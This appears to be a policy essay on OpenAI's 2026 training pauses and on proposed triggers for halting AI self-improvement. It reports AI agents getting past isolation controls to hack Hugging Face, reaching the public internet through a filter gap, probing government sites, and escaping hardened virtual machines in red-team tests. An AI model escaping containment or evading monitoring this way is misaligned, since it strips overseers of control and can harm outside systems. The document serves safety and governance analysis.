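The August restrictions on Astra barely reduced total computing in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, because work on other models offset about 85% of the fall in Astra's computing.

The published percentages also imply that Astra-class work had accounted for only a quarter of the total computing. If it had been using 100 units, it lost 59.2 and other models gained about 50. Those 50 units were a 17.2% increase, so other models must already have been using about 293. The total therefore fell from about 393 units to 384, or just over 2%.

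The restrictions may still have reduced risk. They were meant to keep a potentially dangerous model in secure environments, not to slow OpenAI down, and running a less capable model on the same chips is safer. The fall in Astra-class computing is also a poor measure of lost progress, because most of that computing went to testing safety and security improvements between July 20 and August 6. Part of what OpenAI cut in August may therefore have been safety work.

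OpenAI concluded that computing power is valuable and flexible, and will naturally move to other uses when new controls restrict one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* draws a less comfortable lesson, that the figures measure what a safety restriction achieves even inside a company that wanted it to work. This is a serious weakness for self-improvement, where the danger is the speed of the whole research programme. A halt on one model would leave researchers free to speed up work on the others, perhaps with help from agents just below the Critical threshold.

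### What caused the pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped or restricted work four times in the summer and autumn of 2026. None of the published reasons involved a research automation threshold.

| Date | Reason | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| By July 20 | A long-running model misbehaved in ways earlier tests had missed | Internal access to the model |
| July to August | Agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks |
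| From August 7 | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra | Astra work that fell short of new security requirements |
| September 20 to October 1 | An agent in training reached the public internet | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first and least known case, the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard, open-ended problems but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. This case is the closest of the four to research automation, since carrying out a research project requires the same persistence. Even so, OpenAI paused access because the model misbehaved, not because it was too useful.

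The Hugging Face attack happened during cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, but that they got past the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model involved. Constantin reports that Pachocki's explanation was that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

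The September pause was caused by a gap in a network filter, not by OpenAI's announcement of its research intern two weeks earlier. A training agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web got through the filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then extended the pause to other work with its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

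Some coverage linked this pause to agents' unexpected behavior on federal websites over the summer, which OpenAI had disclosed hours before announcing the pause (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Those incidents added to the pressure on the company, but OpenAI's published explanation for the pause was the network gap. OpenAI told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

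The pause ended on October 1, according to dates OpenAI later gave. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, described new offline training environments and how the company had used its strongest models to attack them. Those models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. This was useful work on whether a model could get out, but it did not address how quickly models were improving.

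### OpenAI's promise to slow or stop

In the September post that announced the intern, OpenAI also made a commitment that covers far more than the Critical threshold. It said that whenever it finds that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk, it will respond appropriately, "including by slowing or stopping" work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI could invoke this commitment if research had only doubled in speed, or if an intern-level system turned out to be harder to control than expected.

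The pauses of 2026 make the promise more credible. OpenAI stopped valuable training without waiting for a model to reach Critical, and accepted what it called great cost and delays. OpenAI can also stop work faster than before. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

But the promise doesn't define an unacceptable risk or specify what evidence would allow work to resume. After a security incident, both are largely clear. If an agent reaches a website that was supposed to be blocked, engineers find the gap, close it and test the fix before training resumes. A dangerous acceleration of research might produce no such incident. OpenAI would see more experiments, better models and more frequent releases, which it would normally count as success. Someone would have to argue for stopping while everything appeared to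 be going well, and the chief executive would have to agree.

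## Proposals to tie product goals and safety thresholds together

A company that agrees in advance on what would trigger a stop doesn't have to make that decision when its research is going best. The trigger has to depend on something the company can't reword when it announces a milestone. Candidates include the length of tasks a model can complete, records of how much research AI does, and the arrival of a more capable model. OpenAI's September 6, 2026 announcement of its research intern is a good test case because the announcement had no consequences under OpenAI's own framework.

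### A halt at a two-month time horizon

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls for a halt when an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, has passed two months. The post concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary but argues that the important thing is to commit to a concrete number beforehand.

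According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

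where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

This rule would not have stopped OpenAI from announcing its intern in September, but it might have required OpenAI to stop before it could announce an automated researcher. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The limit of two months of full-time work is about 336 hours, so at 40 hours Astra was at roughly an eighth of it. On that trend, models would reach the limit after log₂(336/40) ≈ 3.1 doublings, or about 11 months. That would be around August 2027, seven months before OpenAI's target date for the researcher.

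The date is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift of that size would move the date by a little over four months, to late March or mid-December 2027.

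The projection also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose by a nearly constant amount with each doubling. That is mildly reassuring for a two-month limit, though METR had few very long tasks to check it against.

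A two-month horizon may be too long to measure. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR, where she works, had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer tasks, so evaluators can still measure current models, but only roughly.

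A model near the limit would be harder to judge. If the interval stayed as wide, in proportion, as it was for Opus 4.6, a model with an estimated horizon of 61 hours might really be at two months, and evaluators couldn't be confident that a model had crossed the limit until their estimate reached about four and a half months. At the current rate of progress, models would take 13 months to get from the first estimate to the second, and a company could dispute the result throughout. Narrowing the interval would mean finding tasks that take months and paying people to do them. Twenty such tasks, with three people spending two months on each, would take ten person-years.

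An independent body could avoid some of this by treating a model as over the limit unless it could show the model was under, as OpenAI did with Astra's cybersecurity abilities. The body would also need access to models before release. METR publishes a horizon only after a model is public, and by mid-2026 it had none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

Even a precise horizon might not measure the right thing. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR warns that agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with what OpenAI reports about its own research, and found that the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long at an 80% success rate. If a similar gap held at the proposed limit, a company would have to stop when its agents could handle real research tasks of about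 ten hours. The comparison is rough, because the limit uses a 50% success rate and Naam's ratio concerns extrapolations, not METR's direct measurements, but it gives companies a plausible reason to reject the limit. The limit could also come too late if many agents doing short tasks sped up research first.

### Triggers based on automation metrics

OpenAI's September post already contained what Kahn called an "unusually granular picture" of research automation, and Pachocki wants safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside enforcement. A rule could combine the two. Companies would report the same automation metrics on a fixed schedule, and a set level of one of them would require a response. Whether OpenAI would have reached that level by September depends on the metric:

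| Possible trigger | OpenAI's figure | Reached by September 6? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run for more hours than researchers work | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August | Yes, in June |
| The median researcher's daily AI use costs more than an engineer on $300,000 a year ($1,250 a day) | Just over $600 in mid-August; $2,400 in the November figures | Apparently not |
| Agents complete half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help | 46% in October | Probably not |
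| Agents do much of the high-level planning | A minimal share | No |

A threshold based on running time would have required a response three months before the announcement. But running time is also the easiest of these metrics to misread, and Kahn himself described it as research output.

A regulator could use Epoch AI's list of research tasks as a broader measure, and require a response once AI completed most of the tasks in every phase of research, including deciding what to work on, with people only supervising and approving. OpenAI would have been below that level in September, because people still set its priorities. But a company that rated itself on this scale would have an interest in the result.

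Companies can change any of these metrics without changing the danger. If a limit applied to how long agents run, OpenAI could use faster chips, and eight hours of work would take four and count for half as much. If it applied to tasks completed without help, a researcher could send one unnecessary message and the task would count as assisted. Companies have little reason to do this while the metrics only show progress, but they would have a strong reason if a metric could stop their research.

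Measuring the pace of progress directly would leave less room for this. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that an outside group can attempt such a measurement, though the result is likely to be imprecise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate was twice the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times that pace.

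Suppose a law required a response when progress doubled, and future estimates were about as uncertain as this one. If the law applied when the top of the interval reached 2, a central estimate of about 1.3 would trigger it. If it applied only when the bottom of the interval reached 2, the central estimate would have to be about 3.1. The standard of proof would therefore matter as much as the threshold. To apply such a law to OpenAI, a regulator would first have needed a similar assessment of the company.

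Secrecy is another obstacle. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers, which is a reasonable concern if the aim is to slow the field down. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on that evidence, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. With this kind of trigger, the public would have to trust METR's judgement instead of the company's, which would still be an improvement.

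### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a rule that does not require defining an automated researcher. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable frontier model, nobody could use that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei presents the rule as a speed limit because recursive self-improvement ranges from models that write code for filtering data to models that build their successors without human involvement. He considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version of the rule as an experiment.

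The wait would have applied to GPT-6 Astra whatever OpenAI called its agents. OpenAI released the model on September 3 and launched GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on November 17. If the wait had started on the release date, a 60-day wait would have kept GPT-6 Astra from working on its successor until November 2, and a 90-day wait would have kept it from doing any of that work. But a wait that started when OpenAI first had the model would have ended sooner. Astra-class models were already running by July 20, and 60 days from then is September 18. OpenAI could have announced its intern in either case, since most of its evidence probably came from older models.

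annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out when such a clock could start. The developer takes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in training, and files its hash with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, so the developer can't later swap in a different model. For a set number of days, perhaps ten at first and eventually up to 90, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing, though it can continue training it. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint for one specific purpose.

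Someone still has to judge whether a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra scored four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and people could argue about whether that is enough. A company could also try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements. annawang's version prevents this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait, so small gains add up until they count as a significant increase.

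A more serious problem is that research continues during the wait. Suppose research is twice as fast with the old model as without AI, and 2.5 times as fast with the new one. In 60 days with the old model, researchers get as much done as they would in 48 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back only 12 days. These delays add up over successive models, but they remain modest unless each model is far better than the last.

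Detailed modelling also suggests that a waiting period would have a modest effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They note that even a 60-day wait would fall well short of the extra "year or two" Amodei had hoped for in an earlier essay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they aren't independent. Lifland's is also generous, because it assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

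Lifland still thinks the idea is promising, and he would make the wait longer. He also favours capping the computing power companies can use for AI research. A cap would cover all of a company's models, unlike OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra.

Besides any delay to superintelligence, a wait gives testers time with a model before the company relies on it to build the next one. A wait might have exposed the misbehaviour of the long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from internal use that summer, but only if testers had run it for long enough on realistic work. annawang expects such problems to become harder to find in short tests, which is a reason to lengthen the wait as models improve.

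### A same-day disclosure rule

A much lighter rule could leave development unrestricted. For example, any company announcing a research automation milestone could be required to publish the matching threshold rating on the same day. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to include Astra's rating in its September 6 post, next to the claim that it had built an intern. This would have added almost no burden, since the company had published the rating in Astra's system card three days earlier.

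The rule would have to cover every model behind the milestone, including unreleased ones, to be more useful. It would also have to require disclosure of the test scores and the levels that count as a pass. Readers of the September post would then have seen how far Astra had fallen short of High on the debugging test. They would also have known whether OpenAI's staff were using a stronger model than the one OpenAI had publicly rated.

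The company would still write both statements itself. An outside opinion alongside them would help, as METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows. METR had access to a private version of the report and extensive non-public data, and it did not simply endorse the company's verdict. But the review covered models from mid-July, and METR published it on November 5, nearly four months later. A same-day opinion would require evaluators already working inside the company. Amodei has also proposed this, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

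The rule's main weakness is that a company can avoid it by announcing nothing. OpenAI didn't have to publish detailed figures on its agents in September, and if doing so had brought new obligations, it might have published less or avoided calling anything a milestone. Requiring a rating every three months, whether or not a company had something to announce, would remove that incentive, but the rule would then no longer link the threshold to the announcement.

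### The case for separate definitions

None of these proposals gives the product goal and the safety threshold the same definition. A regulator could require a shared definition, so that any company that announced an automated researcher would also be declaring the model Critical, but there is a good case against this requirement.

A company uses product goals to direct its work, so a good goal describes something useful to build. A safety threshold has to cover dangerous systems, including ones that nobody set out to build, such as a fleet of automated interns large enough to transform the pace of research. If the goal and the threshold were the same, the company could take not having met the goal as a sign that it was safe.

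A shared definition would also encourage companies to word their goals to fall just short of it. If building a "fully automated" researcher meant a halt, a company could aim for one "under human supervision" and pay someone to approve whatever it did. OpenAI changed its wording in a similar way between 2025 and 2026, even though no shared definition gave it a reason to. Companies would be much more tempted to do this if they faced a halt, and outsiders would learn less from their goals about what they were trying to build. A company close to its goal might also push to loosen the shared definition, which would weaken the threshold.

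Separate definitions let a company use different evidence for each, as OpenAI did in September. But a company can fix that without merging the definitions. It could require the people who rate a model to consider the usage records that support the product claim, and it could include the scores behind the rating in the announcement. If OpenAI then told the public that its agents could do days of a skilled researcher's work, but told its safety reviewers that the agents fell short of an engineer's assistant, it would have to explain the difference.
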